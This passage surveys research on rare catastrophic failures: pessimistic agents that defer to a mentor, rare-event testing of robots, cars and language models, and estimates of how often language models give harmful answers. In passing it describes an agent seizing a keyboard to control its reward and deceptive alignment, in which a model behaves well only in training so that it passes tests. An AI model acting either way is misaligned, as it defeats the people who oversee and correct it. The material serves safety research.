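Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's models of the world include the true one, and that its models of the mentor include the mentor's true policy. They prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also surpass its mentor. If the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

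Their safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before, even one that the designers cannot describe. Let $w_E$ be the probability the agent initially gives to a twin of the true world, which is identical until event $E$ happens and pays no reward afterwards. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

Until $E$ happens, the agent's experience cannot change the odds between the true world and its twin, just as the turkey's feedings could not change the odds between a kind keeper and one who was fattening it. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin stays in the set of worlds the agent plans for. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

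Cohen and Hutter give the agent every world model that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory. This collection includes a twin world for every event that a program can recognize, within similar limits, from the record of actions, observations and rewards, so the designers don't have to add the twins by hand. That makes the method much broader than an objective that needs a list of disasters.

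The guarantee no longer applies once the mentor has caused the event, so an accident by the mentor could remove the protection. It covers actions that cause the event immediately, but recognizing an action that will eventually cause it may take more computation than the limits allow. The guarantee also would not have saved the turkey, because its slaughter did not depend on its actions.

### The price of a high threshold

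By the formula, if the twin world starts with a probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. With $\beta = 0.95$, there is no guarantee unless the twin starts with a probability above 5%. More complicated disasters generally have less probable twins, so they require a higher $\beta$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which should make the true world, and therefore its twins, more probable before the agent takes over.

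An agent with a threshold this high has to plan for some very strange worlds, including ones where almost anything it does is ruinous. Cohen discusses this in a forum post, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), and admits that it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah warned that the agent might end up always deferring. The theorem rules that out for any $\beta$ below 1, but it gives no bound on how long the agent may defer, which could be far longer than anyone would wait.

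Cohen thinks even a much lower threshold could prevent some dangerous behaviour. For example, an advanced agent might have two theories about its reward. The first is that the reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and the second is that it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. An agent that believed the second theory might seize control of the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that also took the first theory seriously would expect this to displease the operators, so the plan would have a poor worst case.

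Nobody can run the agent as defined, because it would have to update the probabilities of an enormous, possibly infinite, collection of programs and then find the best policy against the worst of them. Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that looks for a simple world model that fits the past but in which the agent's plan does badly. He warns that such approximations might lose the safety guarantee.

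### Learning without trying everything

A second line of theory also relies on a mentor, but it uses a measure of similarity between situations instead of beliefs about whole worlds. It starts with a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent must choose between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the agent can only find out by making an irreversible choice. Most theories of learning avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake can be repaired.

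Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume instead that the agent can ask a mentor what to do. In their model, the payoff $\mu_t(x, y)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if the agent takes action $y$ in situation $x$. Multiplying the payoffs over $T$ steps gives the overall chance of survival. The regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's:

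$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The agent never observes these probabilities. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

The main assumption is *local generalization*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

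Here $\|x - x'\|$ is the distance between two situations and $L$ limits how quickly advice can become dangerous with distance.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent choose in the others. With $L = 1$, a wrong action carries a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks in only 100 sections and guesses in the rest is wrong about half the time. Each step is still very safe, but the agent's chance of getting through a million steps without a catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

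They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Under that assumption, a simple algorithm works. It gives every candidate policy a weight, and it keeps mistakes infrequent by lowering the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step it usually picks a policy at random according to the weights. To keep any mistake from being very dangerous, it takes the policy's action only if the mentor has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks for help. It also asks at random now and then to keep the weights accurate.

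For two possible actions, the expected regret and the expected number of questions grow no faster than

$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\, T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}} \log T \qquad \text{and} \qquad T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T + D^n\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of measurements that describe a situation, $d$ measures how hard the set of policies is to learn, $D$ is the greatest distance between situations the agent meets, and $\sigma$ here measures how evenly those situations are spread. As $T$ grows, the regret and the share of steps with a question both fall to zero. The agent becomes nearly as safe as the mentor while it gradually stops needing one.

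The decline can be extremely slow. If we keep only the powers of $T$, a million steps with one measurement give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With ten measurements, the same number of steps gives a regret of about 0.5 and 720,000 questions, and reaching 0.01 takes $10^{42}$ steps. A camera image contains many thousands of measurements. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible under these assumptions, but its guarantee is too weak to be useful for a robot that works from raw images.

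An agent can avoid catastrophe and still be useless, as the hospital robot would be if it never left the store room. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to reward in tasks where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. The agent's average reward per step approaches what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help again falls to zero. Many earlier guarantees instead compare the agent with a better policy only from wherever the agent has ended up. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because no action there is any better. Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantee is of this kind, so the protection against catastrophe has to come from their separate theorem about unprecedented events.

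This approach depends on measuring similarity well. A thin film of water barely changes a camera image but may greatly change a robot's grip. If the robot measures distance in pixels, a wet floor can look so close to dry floors where the mentor recommended full speed that the algorithm does not query the mentor. Plaut gives the example of spots on an X-ray whose risk jumps above 3 millimetres. A good measure of distance would treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as very different. He considers it an open question whether existing detectors of unfamiliar situations effectively use such a measure, and the CoinRun results are not encouraging.

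### When no one can answer

In these theories, the mentor answers immediately, however many agents ask. Real helpers are slower, and a single event can make many agents ask at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout. Plaut argues that answering requests still takes fewer people than constantly watching every agent. He suggests that agents do nothing or follow a safe fallback policy until help arrives. He also thinks nobody should use agents for high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, although he expects commercial pressure to use them that way anyway.

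Stopping is not always safe. The hospital robot can usually stop in a corridor, but a car that stops in an intersection may block an ambulance, and a surgical robot cannot safely stop halfway through an operation. For such tasks, designers have to prepare a fallback for each stage, and the fallback has to work in the same unfamiliar conditions that caused the doubt.

Some language-model agents can quit a task. In a 2025 experiment led by Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri, which Plaut summarizes, 12 language models each attempted 144 tasks with simulated tools, and another language model rated their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. More precise instructions, such as to quit if they could not rule out harmful consequences, raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The safety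 gain was larger for the Gemini, Claude and GPT models, averaging 0.64. The experiment did not test a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the emphasis on safety may explain part of the improvement.

An agent that quit whenever anything was unfamiliar would never learn which new situations are safe. Sarah Liaw and Plaut addressed this problem in 2026 with an agent that has no mentor. At each step it either follows its trained policy or abstains, which always earns 0. They assume that the trained policy earns a positive reward in fully familiar situations and that this reward changes only gradually with distance from them. If the reward is 10 in familiar situations and can fall by at most 2 for each unit of distance, the policy must still earn at least 2 at a distance of 4. At a distance of 6 it could lose 2, which is little enough that the agent can risk it to learn how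 the policy performs there. At a distance of 1,000 it could lose 1,990, so the agent abstains.

Liaw and Plaut's agent tries the policy in situations within a limited distance, stops using it where the results are bad, and abstains beyond that distance. The limit is wider for agents that will run for longer, since they have more time to benefit from what they learn. Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best possible choices shrinks to zero if situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The agent relies on an assumption of gradual change instead of a mentor, which rules out cases such as a floor that suddenly becomes unsafe.

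### Building doubt into training

The methods described so far use an agent's doubt to choose an action. Three methods from 2026 also use it during training, to change how the agent values rewards or learns from them.

Singha's method is meant for tasks where the reward itself is misleading. The agent moves around a grid and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and 4 for entering certain traps, even though the traps are harmful. It has an ensemble of five value estimates and receives reward ratings from three simulated human annotators. Disagreement within either group lowers an action's score. On the smallest grid, Singha removed parts of the method to see which mattered.

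| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 16.2 |
| Ensemble, but no reduction in score | 14.8 |
| Ensemble and annotators, but no reduction in score | 13.5 |
| Score reduced for disagreement among annotators | 9 |
| Score reduced for disagreement in the ensemble | 4 |
| Score reduced for both | 0 |

Measuring the doubt without acting on it hardly helped. Using the ensemble's disagreement to lower the score removed most of the trap visits, and adding the annotators removed the rest. But the annotators disagreed about the traps because Singha programmed one to rate them as moderately attractive and another to rate them erratically. Real people who were all fooled in the same way would have given no warning.

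In a larger test against other methods, on a 10-by-10 grid, trap visits fell by 94%, from about 4,290 to 274. The average reward also fell, from 166 to 1.2. Singha describes this as intended, because most of the lost reward came from traps. But reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, so the low average may mean that the agent often failed to reach it. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since it gives only 141 and 10 visits for a separate test on a grid of the same size, though the percentage reduction is similar.

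*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Su and Li, 2026) describes an agent that slows its learning when that learning seems unreliable. It keeps a trust score between 0 and 1, which rises when the agent's prediction errors become steadier and falls when they become more erratic. The score scales the learning rate and falls faster than it rises, so the agent learns slowly for a while after a disturbance. The main experiments used a simpler signal, cutting the learning rate by 15% whenever the agent's return dropped sharply between updates.

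To test it, they took 23 saved versions of an agent and disrupted their training by randomly reversing some of the learning signals, so that good actions counted as bad and bad ones as good. The self-doubting agent then reached a better final return than the ordinary one in 13 of the 23 cases and recovered more efficiently in 12. If the two were equally good, chance would produce 13 or more wins about a third of the time. The self-doubting agent did best at recovering from moderate disruptions, winning six of eight cases, but eight cases are too few to be conclusive.

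This kind of doubt also comes too late for the turkey problem. A turkey whose predictions of breakfast kept improving would trust its learning more every day until day 1,001, when it is killed. Lowering the learning rate also only slows updates to the policy, so a robot that has stopped learning can still drive onto a wet floor at full speed.

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) makes each update to the policy pessimistic. The algorithm first finds a small change that would make the policy worse. It then computes an adjustment that would improve the worsened policy and applies it to the original one. The idea is that experience leaves some uncertainty about the right policy, so it is safer to learn as if the current one were a little worse than it looks.

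For a simple policy, they calculate how this changes the lesson from a single action. Suppose the policy draws actions from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and $a$ is how far above the average an action lies. If the action's advantage is $A$, the ordinary update is proportional to $Aa$ and the pessimistic one to

$$A\Delta \, e^{(a^2 - \Delta^2)/2}$$

where $\Delta$ is $a - \rho$ for a bad action and $a + \rho$ for a good one, and $\rho$ sets the amount of pessimism. Take $\rho = 0.1$ and a rare action three standard deviations above the average. If its advantage is −10, the size of the update rises from 30 to about 39. If its advantage is +10, the update falls from 30 to about 23. The agent learns more from a rare action that turns out badly and less from one that turns out well.

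Mani and colleagues added this rule to several existing algorithms and trained simulated robots to reach goals, press buttons, or run without falling. The rule consistently improved safety, performance, or both. It also reduced the number of episodes with very high safety penalties, which matters more for preventing rare accidents than improving the average does. Applying a similar adjustment only to the value network did not make exploration safer, so the benefit came mainly from the pessimistic policy updates.

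The extra weight goes to rare actions, not rare events. In the task with the 1-in-10,000 disaster, the disaster is rare but the risky action is not. Pessimistic updates can make an agent learn more from an unsafe action it has tried, but they don't supply the experience it lacks. They also make the agent slower to adopt unusual actions that turn out well, which could include the cautious behaviour it needs.

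## Can rare failures be found before they happen?

Developers can find some rare failures in advance by making the conditions behind them more common in tests. Researchers have done this with simulated robots, cars and language models, sometimes with thousands of times fewer tests than they would have needed to find the failures by chance. But tests can reveal failures only in situations they can produce.

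### The cost of waiting

The simplest way to test an agent is to run it under ordinary conditions and count its failures. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving this would take for self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

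If people do die, the tester has to estimate a rate, which takes much longer. A count of $x$ deaths gives the rate with a fractional error of about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ at 95% confidence, so an estimate within 20% requires 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A safer car would need even more miles, because its failures would be further apart. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to test for them.

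Waymo's fleet has now driven about 270 million driverless miles, so driving such distances is now feasible. But it drove them in public service, and Kalra and Paddock asked whether testing could prove a car safe before its release. Like the rule of three, their calculation assumes a constant failure rate, so a company that changes its software cannot simply add the miles driven before the change to those driven after it.

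In a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one participant objected that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build one without many precautions, so the better question is how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose they are 90% sure that a car will cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and think it will otherwise cause 5. After 50 million miles without a death, they can be almost 99% sure of the lower rate. That is less than a fifth of Kalra and Paddock's distance, but the result depends heavily on the engineers' initial judgment, which could be overconfident.

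### Making a rare event common

Importance sampling is a statistical method that makes a rare event common in a test and then corrects the results for the change. Suppose an agent fails whenever a certain event occurs, which happens in 1 of every 10,000 episodes. A tester who runs 1,000 ordinary episodes will probably see no failures and estimate the rate as zero. A single failure would make the estimate 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too high. The typical error of such an estimate is about 316% of the true rate.

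The tester can instead set the simulator to produce the event in one episode out of ten, and count each failure as a thousandth of a failure. In 1,000 episodes, the agent will fail about 100 times. These count as 0.1 failures, which gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The number of failures typically varies by about 9.5 from one test to another, so the relative error is about 9.5%. Ordinary testing would need 1.1 million episodes to be as accurate.

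More generally, if an episode $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ in the test, its weight is $p(x)/q(x)$. The estimated failure rate after $n$ episodes is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, C_i$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. This estimate is right on average, provided that every situation that can lead to failure has some chance of appearing in the test.

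An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in almost every test. Suppose the hospital robot can also fail at a blocked doorway, which it meets once in 10,000 deliveries. The tester concentrates on wet floors and happens to make blocked doorways rarer, at one in a million. A test of 1,000 episodes then has a 99.9% chance of including no blocked doorway, in which case the estimate leaves out that danger. If one appears and the robot fails, the failure has a weight of 100 and adds 10 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, which is 1,000 times too much.

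### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A tester therefore needs to know which situations are dangerous. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network to predict them. They worked with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling and began each episode in a random standing pose. After almost 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 10,000 episodes would have had a 91% chance of seeing no falls.

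A network can't learn to predict falls from an agent that hardly ever falls, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on episodes from earlier in the agent's training, when it was weaker and fell often. The predictor was given the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of randomness in the agent's actions. This required no new episodes.

To find a failure, the algorithm draws many starting poses at random, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with new poses until the agent falls. This is efficient because scoring a pose takes far less computation than simulating an episode. The search needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall. It took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, whereas random testing would have needed about three days of computation.

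Estimating how often the agent falls is harder than finding one fall, because the test must also cover less dangerous poses. Here the algorithm draws a pose $x$ and accepts it for testing with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is its predicted risk. After $T$ tests, the estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C_t}{\sqrt{f(x_t)}}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over ordinary poses. If the predictor is accurate, the square root gives the most precise estimate. For example, suppose 1% of poses lead to a fall one time in 100 and the rest lead to one only once in a million. The algorithm then spends about half its tests on the dangerous poses, and it needs about 25 times fewer tests than random sampling for the same precision.

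Uesato and colleagues also tested agents that drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks, where hitting a wall counted as a failure. They tested five agents in each task. The table shows the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, with the range in brackets, and the number needed to estimate one agent's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Test | Driving | Humanoid |
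|---|---|---|
| Find a failure: random testing | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Find a failure: predictor | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |
| Estimate the rate: random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the rate: predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

A simpler method restarted the humanoid from poses that had made it fall during training. This usually found a fall in about 10,000 episodes, but for one of the five agents, none of the old poses caused a fall. That agent had learned to handle those poses but could still fall from others.

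Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 never fell, which left no way to rank them. The predictor soon exposed the weaker ones, and the version it selected was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the risk is the difficulty of the pose multiplied by the fragility of the agent:

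$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ describes the agent. The weaker versions of the agent show which poses are difficult. The strong agent's fragility doesn't matter for the search because it multiplies every pose's risk by the same factor.

This assumption could easily fail for the hospital robot. Its early versions might be slow and clumsy, and fall because they clip door frames. The final version might steer well but fall because it skids on sharp turns, which the earlier versions were too slow to do. A predictor trained on the early falls would direct testers to narrow doorways instead of sharp turns. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach isn't sufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. As a precaution, they suggest running random tests alongside it, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

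### Traffic that tests the car

Car makers face a harder version of the problem, because danger can develop from a long series of decisions by several drivers. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the rarity of dangerous events and the complexity of traffic make each other worse. Rarer events make the learning signal noisier, as they did for the policy gradient, so as a car improves, its ordinary driving provides less information about the failures that remain.

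Complexity also weakens importance sampling. An episode's weight is the product of one ratio for every decision the tester altered. Suppose each altered decision multiplies the weight by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. After ten such decisions, the weight's variance is about 8. After 100, it is about 5 billion, and a handful of episodes with huge weights determine the estimate. An earlier draft, Liu and Feng's *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), gives this as the reason most such tests cover only short scenes with few other road users.

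*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) keeps the weights manageable by changing as few decisions as possible. In its simulator, the other cars usually drive as recorded human drivers do. At selected moments, one of them may make a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the car under test, and a neural network sets the probability of that move.

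The curse of rarity also affects the training of the network that controls the traffic, because most moments of driving contain no opportunity for a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore cut those moments out of the training data and joined the rest together. They first tried this on a simpler task, in which the surrounding cars learned to cause as many crashes as possible. The method discarded 80% of episodes entirely and more than 99% of all steps. The cars learned to cause crashes when trained this way, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

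In a simulated 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in 6 million runs with ordinary traffic and about once in 300 with the trained traffic. After weighting, the two methods agreed on the rate, types and severity of crashes. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs with ordinary traffic and about 91,000 with the trained traffic.

The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks and had it react to virtual traffic. The testing needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million each in ordinary traffic. The larger figures were calculated, because nobody could drive that many runs.

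A test can cause more crashes without becoming more accurate, so crash counts alone don't show whether it is improving. In another version of the method, the network learned only from traffic it was currently controlling. The crash rate in the simulator rose steadily during training, but the weighted estimate was too low.

Feng and colleagues varied only the road layout and the movement of other vehicles. They did not vary the weather, temporary road works or traffic signals. Waymo's recent troubles with dark traffic lights and closed freeway lanes involved conditions like these. Feng and colleagues suggest their approach could include such conditions, but someone would first have to collect enough data on how often each occurs.

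Some developers now use world models, neural networks that learn from recorded video and other sensor data, to generate rare scenes, such as a flooded street or a horse on the freeway, without waiting for a car to encounter them. Testing on these scenes can expose failures, but estimating a failure rate also requires the probability of each scene in real traffic. A generated scene can also look right but behave wrongly. For example, if the model draws a wet road with the grip of a dry one, the car could pass a test that it should fail.

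Developers can also search real driving for rare events. Tesla has proposed a "shadow mode", which compares the software's decisions with the human driver's to find situations worth studying. Liu and Feng note that the published literature gives no details of how it works.

### From a small test to a billion questions

A language model can answer far more questions in a day than its developers could ever check. If 100,000 people each ask a question with a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one person gets a dangerous answer. A test with 1,000 such questions would miss the problem 99% of the time.

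Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to extract more information from a small test. For each question, they measure the probability $p$ that the model will give a harmful answer, even if it gives a harmless one when asked. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of questions increases. Extreme value theory, which earlier helped to estimate large financial losses, suggests that for large $n$ the top 1-in-$n$ question follows a straight line:

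$$-\log n = a\psi + b, \qquad \psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten riskiest questions in the test and extend the line to larger numbers.

Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a $10^{-6}$ probability of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If this pattern continues with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the riskiest question in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could therefore predict a serious problem from a test in which the model never gave a harmful answer.

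They tested this on several versions of the language model Claude, using questions meant to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the riskiest question was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000. But the average error across all the forecasts was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

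The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the questions. This matters because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while one that is too high usually leads to extra checks.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of information, the typical error was only a factor of about 1.5. The method also predicted fairly well which developer instructions would make a model choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

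Jones and colleagues forecast failures for at most about 1,000 times as many questions as they tested, because checking a forecast for billions of questions would have cost too much. They also drew the test questions and the questions covered by the forecasts from the same source, but in real use, people change their questions when the model refuses and find new uses for it.

Even small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer, so a single question is a poor guide to the risk of a topic. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the language model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with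 the worst rewording.

In one study, researchers used importance sampling to estimate how likely models were to give harmful answers. To make such answers common, they built an unsafe copy of each model by adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sampled answers from the copy and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

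They also sent each of 313 harmful requests to five models, 10,000 times per model. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it did so at least once for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%.

Another language model judged whether the answers were harmful, and with so many attempts, even rare errors by the judge can distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on 63% of the requests. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge wrongly flagged answers less often than that, at least for Olmo. The method also requires access to a model's internals, and the experiments covered only small models that answered single questions without extended reasoning.

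### Estimating what no search can find

Importance sampling works by producing examples of the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for methods that don't need any. They give the example of a secure hash function, a program that scrambles data. Finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate because all outputs are roughly equally likely.

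Wu and Hilton studied language models with one, two or four layers, which is tiny by current standards. They gave each model random text and tried to estimate how often a particular word or word fragment would be its top prediction for what came next. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these by running each model about 4 billion times, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

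Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for text that would trigger the rare output. A third, called quadratic logit decomposition, used samples of the model's internal activity just before it produced a word. It split each sample into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. With 65,000 samples, this creates about 4 billion artificial ones, some of which may trigger the output even if none of the real samples did. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, in which case many of the combinations would never occur in the model.

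To score an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$, Wu and Hilton used

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

The error measure is zero for a perfect estimate, about 1.4 for one ten times too high, and about 6.7 for one ten times too low. The two search methods did best, and the recombination method came third. A fourth method, which fitted a bell curve, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every output.

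In this comparison, the search methods often found no example and returned an estimate of zero, for which the score is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. This is a practical flaw, because a developer who needs these estimates does not know the true probabilities and could not make that adjustment.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) propose a score that stays finite when the estimated probability is zero and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. They also adapt a method called multilevel splitting, which breaks a very rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, an event with a one in a billion probability could consist of nine steps, each with a one in ten chance of following from the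 one before. The algorithm keeps the samples that get past each step, makes varied copies of them and continues from the copies.

When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the recombination method in two of the three models and nearly tied in the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombination method could score better because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic behaviour might reasonably prefer it for that reason, even though it is less accurate.

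### Does training on staged events work?

Trainers, like testers, can make rare events common. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) assumes a simulator in which the trainer can change the probability of a rare event that does not depend on the agent's actions. The agent learns from the altered simulator but weights its observations so that its estimates still converge on the real-world values.

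Without the weights, an agent that trains on too many disasters can become too cautious. Suppose a risky action earns a reward of 1 each time but loses 5,000 one time in 10,000. Its true average is 0.5, so it is better than a safe action that earns 0. If the simulator produces the disaster one time in ten and the agent treats this as the real rate, the average becomes −499 and the agent will avoid the action. Weighting each disaster by 0.001 and each ordinary result by 1.11 brings the average back to 0.5.

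In the 2022 draft, Liu and Feng argue that a car needs to learn from near misses as well as crashes. Crashes show the car only what to avoid, and it also needs examples of what works, which near misses provide. Much of the driving before a crash may be harmless, and penalizing all of it would teach the car nothing useful.

Experiments mostly support training on staged events when designers know what the danger is. This training helped Paul and colleagues' simulated ant, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze agents and the language models in *GPT-Red*. Feng and colleagues' success is less direct evidence because they trained the traffic to cause crashes and left training the car being tested for later work.

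An agent trained on staged dangers may learn to handle only those examples and not the whole class, as KataGo's losses to new rings showed. Developers who reuse the training scenes as the final test would miss such failures, so they should keep some of the staged events out of training.

Wu and Hilton suggest training a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. If the estimate comes from a search method, this means finding inputs that trigger the output and training on them, which developers already do. Training on an estimate based on the model's internal activity could reduce the risk of failures for which nobody has found an example. This is only a proposal so far, and a model might learn to lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

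### What a test cannot show

Every estimate in these studies describes performance under the test's conditions. If dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common on real roads as in a simulator, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins will be about ten times too low. Simulating more miles will not correct this error, and the reported margin of error will not include it. Reweighting the results also cannot account for a situation that the simulator never produces, such as the hospital robot's wet floor.

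Searching for failures also has no clear stopping point. A fall found by Uesato and colleagues' search shows that the agent can fail, but if a search finds nothing, the agent may be safe or the search may have missed the cases where it fails.

Wu and Hilton raise the more difficult possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a model checks for signs of whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. Such a model would pass ordinary tests however long they lasted, just as a turkey's 1,000 feedings are consistent with both a kind keeper and one who is fattening it. A judge that reads the model's answers may not help either. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable enough model could do harm in ways the judge does not detect.

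Wu and Hilton suggest a possible test. The tester would describe a range of inputs wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model could encounter in use, then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour across that range. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not satisfy it by accident, since such a wide range would contain a lot of nonsense.

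A search would still have to find an input that the model treats as real use. If only something like a long secret password triggered the failure, no search could succeed, and only a method that uses the model's internal activity would have a chance. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, which used models with at most four layers and failures one word long, the best such method did worse than searching.

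## Can an agent be ready for events nobody has imagined?

Most of the remedies so far work only on dangers that someone has already thought of, such as a wet floor that a tester stages or a loss of 50,000 that a designer adds to the list of possible outcomes. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that this limit comes from the way researchers define reinforcement learning, so better algorithms for the same problem will not remove it. They want agents that succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations that nobody could have foreseen.

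### Uncertainty without probabilities

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. He kept the word "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can measure the odds, and wrote that a measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". A casino faces risk because it knows the odds of its games, and so does a fire insurer, because it can estimate from its records how often houses burn.

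Lehman and colleagues borrow an example from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Before the wheel existed, nobody could have estimated the probability of its invention, because describing the event clearly enough to do so would have meant inventing the wheel. The hospital robot's designers are in a similar position if they have never thought about grip.

### The closed world

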